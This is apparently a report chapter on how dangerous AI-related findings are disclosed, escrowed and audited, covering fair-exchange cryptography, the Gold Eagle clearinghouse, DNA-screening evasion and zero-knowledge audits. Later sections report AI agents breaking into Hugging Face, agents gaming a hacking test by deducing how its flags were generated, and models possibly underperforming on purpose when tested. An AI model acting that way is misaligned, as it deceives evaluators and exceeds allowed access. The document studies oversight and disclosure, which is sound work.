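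Existing policies allow for such cases. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that were unusually hard to repair, and Silvanovich says it will make more on rare occasions. The security firm Trail of Bits reserves the right to delay publication when a flaw is severe enough or a repair complex enough. These exceptions are sensible, but a vendor can seek one by arguing that its flaw is too dangerous to reveal.

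Whether the threat to publish is acceptable depends largely on how long the secret would last anyway and whether people could use the information to protect themselves. If attackers are about to find a software flaw on their own, publishing it adds less harm and warns users. A company can switch off a vulnerable program before a repair exists, but almost nobody could protect themselves using the details of a method for making a pathogen. Threatening to publish those details would therefore endanger the public with almost no benefit to it.

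A holder can make a threat more credible by threatening to disclose only the outer layers of the finding. Suppose a researcher's announcement of the product, the severity and the missed deadline would do 1 unit of harm to users and cost the vendor 4 in lost business. The researcher would carry out this threat, because the researcher's credibility is worth 5, and the vendor would rather spend 2 on the repair than lose 4. The announcement must still be vague enough that a capable model can't work out the rest of the finding.

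Even this limited threat fails when the recipient can't fix the problem. If the finding is a way to get weapons advice from a model that anyone can download, the developer can't recall the copies. The holder would do better to tell people who can block a later step in making the weapon, such as the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

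## Escrow and trusted intermediaries

Staged disclosure reduces what each side can lose at any one step, but one of them still has to go first. A third party can remove that problem by collecting what both sides owe and handing it over only when everything has arrived. Home buyers routinely use this kind of escrow. Escrow suits a dangerous finding less well, partly because a third party that reads the finding will still know it afterward.

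### What a keeper can hold

The third party, or *keeper*, can hold the finding, a key to it, money, or a secret from each side.

| What the keeper holds | What this secures | What the keeper can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The finding | Control over who gets it later, and on what terms | Everything, unless the holder encrypts it |
| A decryption key | Delivery of a finding that the recipient already has in encrypted form | Nothing, as long as it never gets the encrypted file |
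| Money | Payment on delivery, or a deposit against a later breach | Only the terms of the deal |
| A secret from each side | A swap in which both sides deliver or neither does | Both secrets, unless the parties encrypt them |

Suppose a developer has found a way to get weapons advice from another lab's model. The finding is worth 10 to that lab, and the agreed price is 8. An exchange through escrow could go like this:

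1. The two companies write down what the finding must contain, the price, a deadline and who will settle disputes.
2. The developer sends the lab the encrypted finding and gives the key to the keeper.
3. The lab pays 8 to the keeper.
4. An expert whom both sides accept opens the file and compares it with the written description.
5. If the file matches, the keeper sends the key to the lab and the money to the developer. If it doesn't, or if the deadline passes, the keeper returns the money and destroys the key.

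The lab pays because it ends up with 2 if it does, whereas if it refuses, it never gets the key and ends up with 0. This overcomes Arrow's disclosure paradox as far as the price is concerned, and the expert's check gives the lab evidence of what it is buying. Without the expert, fewer people would know the finding, but the lab would have to pay for the file based only on its description.

If the deal fails, the lab still has the encrypted file. After the cryptographic discoveries of 2026, the developer shouldn't assume that the file will stay unreadable for decades. It would be safer to leave the file with a second keeper until the lab has paid.

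Escrow works for promises that the recipient can keep before it sees the finding, such as a promise to pay or to hand over a finding of its own. It can't secure a repair this way, because the lab needs the finding to make the repair. It also can't secure silence, because the keeper has nothing left to withhold once the lab has the key.

### Why two labs cannot swap secrets fairly on their own

Two labs that each have a finding might prefer to swap them directly. If neither trusts the other, no sequence of messages can guarantee that both deliver or neither does. Only the lab that receives a message learns anything from it, so one lab must be the first to get the other's finding. It can then stop sending messages, and the other lab gets nothing. Adding receipts or confirmations only changes which message first gives one lab the other's finding.

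Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help, because a lab can send nothing and blame the network. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner formally proved in 1999 that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own. They showed that a method for doing so would also let computers reach agreement when one of them may crash and messages may take any length of time, which earlier researchers had proved impossible. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible even when messages arrive within a known time, unless everyone trusts some process beforehand.

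A trusted third party makes simultaneous exchange easy. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two anonymous people who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. The third party collects both signed identity cards, then forwards each one to the other person.

Richard Cleve's 1986 work on coin flips shows how much unfairness must remain without a third party. If two people could swap secrets fairly, they could also flip a fair coin at a distance. Each would secretly pick 0 or 1, then they would swap numbers, and a match would mean heads. Cleve proved that in any procedure with a fixed number of rounds, one side can bias the coin by quitting at a well-chosen moment. The bias is at least some constant divided by the number of rounds, so adding rounds can reduce it but not eliminate it.

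These proofs concern guarantees against a party that will cheat whenever it can. Two labs that expect to deal with each other for years may manage a direct swap, just as a small reputational penalty was enough to make the sale in ten pieces work.

### Releasing a key bit by bit

Cleve's result still allows exchanges that are nearly fair. Each lab can encrypt its finding with a 128-bit key and send the encrypted file to the other. They then take turns revealing their keys, one bit at a time. A lab that quits is never more than one bit ahead, so the other has to try at most twice as many keys as the quitter to guess the remaining bits.

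Gradual release is fair only if the two sides have similar computing power. Suppose a large developer can try 2^50 keys a day and a small auditor 2^40. The developer quits when it has 50 bits left to find and the auditor has 51. The developer then needs at most a day to find the rest, while the auditor needs up to 2^11 days, more than five years. AI developers have far more computing power than almost anyone they might deal with, so gradual release would suit two leading labs better than a lab and its auditor.

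Each side also needs proof that the bits it receives are genuine. Cryptographers have designed such proofs, but they can only show that the bits belong to the right key, and the file may still contain a worthless finding. Another drawback for dangerous material is that if the exchange breaks down late, both labs may be able to work out the remaining bits, whereas a failed escrow deal leaves both findings sealed.

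### A third party on call

A keeper can also stay out of the exchange unless something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol of this kind for swapping digital signatures, and it can be adapted to encrypted data. In outline, two labs would use it as follows:

1. Each lab sends the other a copy of its finding that only the third party can open, with a proof that the copy contains what they agreed.
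2. One lab sends its finding in readable form, and the other replies with its own.
3. If the reply never comes, the lab that is still waiting takes its sealed copy to the third party. The third party makes sure that both sides have delivered, then opens the copy.

Neither side gains by cheating, because the other can still get the missing item. Either side can also force the exchange to a fair end without the other's cooperation, so neither has to wait indefinitely. If both behave well, the third party reads nothing and may never learn that the exchange took place, which is an advantage over ordinary escrow when every extra reader is a risk.

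The proof that comes with the sealed copy is the difficult part. A computer can test whether a digital signature is valid, but no such test exists for whether a document honestly describes how a lab drew a dangerous capability out of its model. Two labs could prove that a sealed copy matches a hash commitment, but someone would still have to read it to settle a dispute about its quality. The protocols are also easy to get wrong. An automated analysis of a related contract-signing protocol, designed by the same three cryptographers, showed that a dishonest signer could produce inconsistent versions of the contract.

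### Splitting a key among trustees

A holder that doesn't trust any single keeper can divide the key among several. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method that lets any *k* of *n* keepers recover a secret, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

For *k* = 2, the method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line could be *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The three trustees get the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the secret at *x* = 0. A trustee with only one point can't work out the secret, because a line through that point could lead to any secret. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a single share doesn't make some secrets more likely than others. For larger *k*, the method uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

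Choosing *k* and *n* involves a trade-off between the risk of leaks and the risk of losing access. Suppose each trustee has a 5 percent chance of leaking its share to the same attacker and a 10 percent chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key leaks | Chance that nobody can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper | 5% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
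| Any 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27.1% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Requiring two of three trustees is better than relying on a single keeper in both respects, and three of five is better still, but these gains depend heavily on the trustees' independence. If one event, such as a flaw in software they all use, also has a 2 percent chance of exposing every share at once, the chance of a leak rises to 2.7 percent for two of three and 2.1 percent for three of five, and adding more trustees would help very little.

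In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. It planned to split each chip's key between two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a branch of the Treasury, so that an investigator would need both halves to listen in. Critics objected that the agencies weren't independent of each other, since both belonged to the executive branch. For a capability finding, trustees in different countries and different kinds of organization would be harder to coerce together, but slower to act when someone urgently needed the key.

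### Toxins that slipped past DNA screening

One of the few dangerous findings whose handling is public concerns companies that make DNA to order. These companies use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether AI protein-design tools could evade this check. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, rewriting its sequence but keeping its structure and active sites. Two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which did not detect them.

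The researchers had gone directly to the leaders of those two companies. They then told people who could build a fix, including Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. They decided they could also safely tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such people were already close to the problem. Otherwise, they borrowed a procedure from the emergency response teams that handle unknown software flaws. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work that ended with a patch sent to DNA-synthesis companies worldwide.

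The team published its results in *Science* in October 2025 but held back some of the data and software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the authors and the journal decided this together. They gave the withheld material to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which decides who has a legitimate reason to see it.

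Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement, in which IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from low-risk summaries up to the software that generated the sequences. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential. The plan also provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

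IBBIS was a sensible choice to keep the data. One of its staff members, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper, so the organization already knew the finding, and storing the data there exposed it to few new people. But a scientist who wants to challenge the paper has to request the data from an organization that helped write it.

This elaborate procedure probably offers less protection than it appears to. The team's own test for whom to include implies that some outsiders could repeat the experiment in an afternoon. IBBIS mainly keeps a ready-made collection of sequences and software away from people who couldn't produce it themselves. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the patched software.

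In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 of the altered sequences into about 700,000 fragments, as a buyer might do to escape notice. Two of the four patched tools reliably flagged the altered sequences from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and newer versions of the other two did better than their predecessors. The fragments are again available only through IBBIS. The four tools differ considerably on 50-nucleotide fragments, but the paper identifies their makers only by number, so a DNA supplier can't learn from it which one to buy.

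The disclosure succeeded partly because it depended little on the recipients' promises. DNA suppliers lose customers and reputation if they ship a toxin, so they wanted both the repair and the secrecy. IBBIS faces a harder task with later applicants, who can copy what they receive and have no screening business to protect.

### International organizations as keepers of secrets

Governments have long faced a similar choice about nuclear intelligence. A state whose spies discover a secret nuclear plant may want other countries to act, but publishing the evidence could expose the informant or intercepted message behind it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, 2019) argues that an international organization can ease this problem if it can act on intelligence without disclosing it. The state gives its evidence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can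 press for an inspection and report its own conclusions to other governments without revealing the source.

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument with new data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and with the full set of cases in which states were suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. After the IAEA improved its ability to protect intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Better secrecy may not be the only cause. The agency was also strengthening its inspections after discovering in 1991 how much of Iraq's programme it had missed, and the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for seeking nuclear weapons.

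A keeper of this kind can persuade governments but has little power to compel them. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site. The board backed the agency's demand for an inspection, and the following month North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

As Carnegie and Carson acknowledge, secrecy also gives influence to the states that supply intelligence, because they choose what the agency sees. An accused state also has trouble answering evidence it can't examine. When the IAEA questioned Iran in 2008 about alleged weapons work, some states that had supplied documents would not let the agency give Iran copies, and the agency complained that this made its task harder.

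The elicitation method behind a capability finding is like an intelligence source in that most governments can act on the finding without seeing the method. The IAEA's conclusions carry weight largely because its inspectors can look for themselves. An AI counterpart would need to run its own tests on the model, or it would only be repeating what the finding's holder told it.

### Gold Eagle

The United States created an intermediary for software flaws in 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were to advise. The clearinghouse would keep organizations from duplicating each other's software scans, check the flaws they found, and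 coordinate repairs. Participation is voluntary. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports.

Anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, a reporting platform that, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes software, added after the launch, that checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, where the agency coordinates disclosure and repair. At the launch, officials were still building a system for distributing the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

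The announcement left out many of the terms that would matter to a holder. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) points out that it did not specify how long findings would stay among the participants, whether a software company could warn its own customers, or what commitments anyone would make to produce and install patches. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. The White House declined to name the companies involved, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), though Anthropic has said it will take part. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*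 (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organizations decide what to repair first.

Gold Eagle's legal protection for holders comes mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide to the programme, lists the Act's benefits as confidentiality and protection from liability, antitrust law and regulatory enforcement. The guide advises companies to check whether the Act covers everything they would do through Gold Eagle. Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a bill to extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not agreed by early November.

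This uncertainty may keep the most dangerous flaws out of the system. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, warns in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that without clearer protection, companies may hesitate to report flaws, particularly those that have no fix yet.

Gold Eagle handles reports of individual dangerous flaws that AI models find, and has no announced role in handling the methods used to find them. The damage from a single leaked report is therefore limited to one product, whereas a leaked elicitation method could expose thousands.

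### Can a holder trust the keeper?

A keeper that reads the finding might also leak it. If the recipient has a 10 percent chance of leaking and the keeper has a 5 percent chance, the chance of a leak rises from 10 to 14.5 percent. The recipient can also blame the keeper for a leak. If this halves the probability of detecting the recipient's leak, from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty needed to deter the recipient in the worked example doubles from 30 to 60.

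Some leaks are mistakes. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in October that someone had sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. A flaw in the web language PHP also leaked a day early. One researcher then published a reconstruction of it before a patch existed, and attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew about it. Security teams label sensitive reports to show who may read them, but the labels have no legal force.

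A keeper that stores many findings is also an attractive target for hackers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network was investigating unauthorized access to some of its systems. No public information links that intrusion to Gold Eagle, but the clearinghouse is also part of the Treasury.

Courts and governments can force a keeper to open what it holds. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over the keys that protected all its customers' traffic, because investigators wanted one customer's messages. Its owner, Ladar Levison, eventually complied and closed the company. A keeper that has only one share of a key can't be forced to reveal the whole key, which is a strong argument for splitting keys. When the keeper is a government, public-records laws create a less obvious risk. Speaking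 for the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) asked Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* to clarify when agencies might have to publish sensitive information that companies had given them voluntarily.

The keeper may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose someone would pay it 16 for a sealed finding, and the chance of being caught is 0.2. If exposure would end its business, its future profits must be worth at least 80 to keep it honest. At a profit of 1 per exchange, it would have to expect 80 more exchanges, and dangerous findings may be too rare for that. A keeper that has stored ten findings could sell them all for 160, so future profits of 80 would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A keeper should therefore destroy each key as soon as it is no longer needed.

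IBBIS has an endowment, so it can stay in business without approving requests, which avoids one conflict of interest. But an endowed keeper also has less income to lose if it is careless. Government keepers can have a different conflict. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and can benefit from flaws that nobody has repaired, yet the June order gave it a part in forming Gold Eagle and set no explicit limit on its use of incoming reports.

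A holder can reduce these risks by limiting what the keeper learns. It can choose an organization that already has the finding, or give the keeper only a share of a key. If the contents must be inspected, a program might do this instead of a person, running in a secure enclave, which is hardware designed to hide a program's data even from the machine's owner.

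## How an auditor can check a finding without carrying it away

An auditor has to determine whether a finding is real, or whether a model lacks a dangerous ability. Its staff can't unlearn what they see, so the holder wants the auditor to reach a reliable verdict while learning as little else as possible.

### Secrets on both sides

Auditors have secrets to protect too. As with FrontierMath, a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves.

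Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, state the conflict formally. Each side has a private set, *P*, of things it knows and wants to keep from the other. It also has a required set, *R*, of things the other knows and it needs to learn. A privacy problem exists when one side's private set overlaps the other's required set. The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

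*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(auditor) ≠ ∅ and *P*(auditor) ∩ *R*(developer) ≠ ∅

An auditor may need a version of the model without safeguards, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and some facts about its training, all of which the developer would rather keep to itself. The developer, in turn, needs assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits and guarding what it learns. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the auditor work, but this reveals the test questions, which the developer doesn't otherwise need to see.

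In practice, the developer usually gets its way. Outside auditors mostly reach a model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. If it promises not to, they can't easily check. Bucknall and colleagues add that auditors have little bargaining power under voluntary agreements, since the developer can withdraw. They compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran cleaner during it. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place.

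There is a case for letting the developer watch the audit. After an early audit by the group now called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers know their models best, but they think deeper access would give auditors most of the same benefit with less loss of independence. That seems right for test questions but less clear for methods, where a few hours of a developer's advice might save an auditor weeks.

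### Sealing a finding with a hash

The simplest technique, publishing a hash, proves only that the holder had a particular document by a particular date. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives an entirely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. The holder publishes the string now and the document later, and anyone can then run the function on the document and check that the strings match.

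When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it could describe very few of the flaws the model had found, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents on flaws and attacks they already had, including a 56-character hash for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines. They promised to replace each hash with its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

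An auditor can't judge the quality of a hashed document until the holder reveals it, because the hash of a worthless document looks just like the hash of a discovery. A holder can also hash many documents and reveal only the flattering ones. For example, someone who hashes a prediction of every possible election result will always have a correct one to reveal. To prevent this, the holder can number its hashes and agree in advance to reveal the document behind each one.

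Onlookers can work out a short document from its hash by hashing guesses until one matches, as they did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it makes guessing infeasible, and the holder can reveal the string along with the document.

Recipients can use hashes too. A rival lab that fears being accused of copying could hash its own research notes before it looks at a finding. In a dispute, it could then reveal the relevant notes to prove that it already had the idea. In an audit, the developer could hash the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model) before seeing any questions, and the auditor could hash its questions before seeing the model, so that neither side could later change the weights or questions undetected.

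### Answering the auditor's challenges

A holder can show that it has a capability by using it on targets the auditor chooses. To test an attack on encryption, the auditor generates a new key pair, gives the holder the public key and asks for the private key. To test a hacking capability, the auditor puts a random string, or "flag", on a protected machine and asks the holder to retrieve it. The auditor learns that the capability exists and roughly how strong it is, without learning the method.

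The auditor should pick the targets, since a holder that picks its own can choose the few on which its method works. Suppose the auditor draws ten targets at random from a long list and the holder breaks them all. A method that worked on only 74 percent of the list would do that about 5 percent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is higher than 74 percent. If the holder breaks twenty out of twenty, the auditor can be equally confident that the rate is above 86 percent.

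A flag proves a break-in only if there is no other way to get it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the OpenAI hacking test of July 2026 worked out within hours how the test generated its flags, and could then produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. An auditor should therefore generate each flag at random rather than by a formula.

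Concealing the method can be difficult too. Whoever runs the target machine can record the attack, so a holder with a valuable method may insist that a third party run that machine. The auditor also can't tell from a captured flag whether the model worked alone or had help from the holder's best engineers. The auditor could find out by watching the attack, but might then see the method.

Some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to demonstrate. An auditor can't ask for a working pathogen, for example, so the two sides have to agree on a harmless substitute and then judge how strongly success with it indicates the dangerous capability.

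### A proof that reveals nothing else

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, Alice has two closed cups with 37 marbles in each, and she wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are.

1. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets.
2. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket. Alice pours, so that he can't count as the marbles fall.
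3. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket and finds 100 in both.

Bob learns nothing about the number 37, because he would have found 100 whatever the number was and could have written down that result before they started.

If the cups really held 37 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets of 63 and 60 and hope that Bob paired them as she wanted. He would do so half the time and find 100 in each. Otherwise he would find 97 and 103. If they repeat the test ten times with newly filled cups and buckets, Alice's chance of cheating undetected in all ten is 1 in 1,024.

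### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms inspectors face the same problem as the auditor. To verify that a state is dismantling real warheads rather than fakes, they have to examine objects whose secret design could help others build a bomb. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Inspectors would compare each object with a reference warhead they had good reason to trust, such as one picked at random from a deployed missile.

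The state being inspected fires neutrons through each object at a set of detectors behind it. The pattern of neutrons that get through would reveal the design, much as an X-ray would, so the state secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of a genuine warhead's pattern. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total. Inspectors decide at random which set of loaded detectors goes behind the reference and which goes behind the object under test. A fake produces uneven totals unless the state has loaded one set with the negative of the fake's pattern and the inspectors happen to put that set behind the fake.

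The loaded detectors serve the same purpose as Alice's buckets. Neutron counts vary randomly, but this variation doesn't reveal the design, because its size depends only on the total. If every detector is expected to reach 10,000, totals will typically vary by about 100 in either direction, for thick and thin parts of the warhead alike. Missing material that shifted a total by 500 would stand out.

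In the neutron scheme, no instrument ever records the warhead's design. In other schemes, a computer measures the warhead and shows the inspectors only a green or red light, so both sides have to trust a machine that has held the secret measurements.

The 2014 paper tested the idea in simulations. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton built a version using detectors without electronics, and used it to distinguish different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT demonstrated another method, which identifies isotopes by the gamma rays they emit and masks the result with a foil whose composition the inspectors don't know. It distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for fake ones, but neither this experiment nor the Princeton one used a real warhead.

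The neutron method shows that two objects match, so it needs a trusted reference. When an auditor checks whether a developer has released the same AI model that the auditor tested, the tested model can serve as that reference, but a newly discovered capability has no reference to match.

### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google used a mathematical zero-knowledge proof to support a dangerous finding. Its researchers had designed circuits, or sequences of operations, that a future quantum computer could use to break elliptic-curve cryptography. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) gives their size as roughly 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 2.6 million of one resource-intensive type of operation. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains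 that the proof lets outsiders verify the company's estimates without seeing the attack. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, describes it as a compromise that gave defenders the information they needed for planning while withholding what attackers needed.

Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of apparently better circuits. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that it had exploited bugs in Google's proof software and had made no quantum breakthrough. Google then fixed the bugs. Its scientific claims were unaffected, but the episode shows that an auditor has to examine the software behind a proof as well as the proof.

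The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called the approach reasonable for a disclosure problem with no good precedent, but asked what the proof covered. Google had concluded that early quantum computers could break a key in as little as nine minutes. That figure depends on the speed of machines that nobody has built, and a proof about a circuit can't establish that speed.

The circuits stayed secret for about two months before others reproduced and improved them. Gidney writes that the team hadn't expected the proofs to last the year. The proof may even have sped up the search, since it gave competitors an exact target and certainty that it was reachable. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but makes the claim that a result is possible more credible.

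### Proofs about AI models

For an AI model, the secret is usually the weights, and the statement might be "the model with this hash scored 62 percent on these questions". An audit could run as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. The auditor supplies the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that the answers came from those weights by the correct arithmetic.
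4. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less computing power than producing it.

In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a design for such proofs, the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that they support the claimed result. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) attaches a proof to each answer the model gives. Customers could then confirm that they were using the model the auditor had tested, not one the developer swapped in later. The proofs stay the same size however large the model is.

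Producing them is still too expensive for the largest models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called the cost prohibitive in April for models with tens of billions of parameters. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that the extra time and computing for leading models would be orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. An audit needs far fewer answers than a public service, so it could bear a higher cost per answer, but probably not one this high.

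The proofs also protect mainly the developer. In the standard form that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes, the model is private and the test questions are public. *zkLLMPoT* also makes the model's architecture public, which many developers treat as a trade secret. Bucknall and colleagues found that earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits let the developer see the whole audit. An auditor can stop the developer from training on the questions by requiring a hash of the weights before revealing them, but it can't safely reuse the questions on the next model. Trask and colleagues avoid revealing the questions by running them and the model together in a secure enclave.

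A proof also cannot show that a test measures the right thing. It can establish that a model scored 62 percent on a biology exam, but experts still have to decide whether a model with that score would help someone make a weapon.

### Showing that a capability is absent

A developer that wants to release a model often needs to show that the model can't do something. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can't establish this. Although a success proves that the model has the capability, a failure may mean only that the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of common software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

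A zero-knowledge proof of the 5 percent score would have been valid but badly misleading, because it would have shown that the model failed with those prompts and tools, but not that it would fail with others. A model might also perform poorly on purpose if it recognised the test.

To check a claim that a model is safe, an auditor can at best search for dangerous capabilities harder than any likely attacker would. This requires a model without safeguards, plenty of computing power and the freedom to change approach as the auditor learns. The techniques that conceal the most are therefore the least useful for checking such claims. Auditors usually need to see confidential material, and developers increasingly ask them to do so on the developers' own premises.

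### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The three also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

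The investigators could request data from OpenAI but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions left out whether the misbehaviour was part of a wider pattern. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI dictated the terms and that the report may be incomplete.

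OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on how to describe each removal. The report marks several removals, including some context on how the main model was trained. Its first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

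METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledges in a footnote that its staff knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but a statement about what OpenAI removed doesn't cover what the auditors themselves chose to leave out.

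### Who controls the redactions

The terms have varied considerably between reviews. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its 2025 report on GPT-5, and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. METR's Lucas Sato later listed the removals, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that they had not affected the conclusions. METR had more freedom in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted text, and METR's public review (METR, 2026) discussed the redactions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found parts of the reasoning weak.

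METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers and included the same kind of statement about redactions as the Hugging Face report. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

METR and Redwood worked under the tightest terms when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents in July and August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary.

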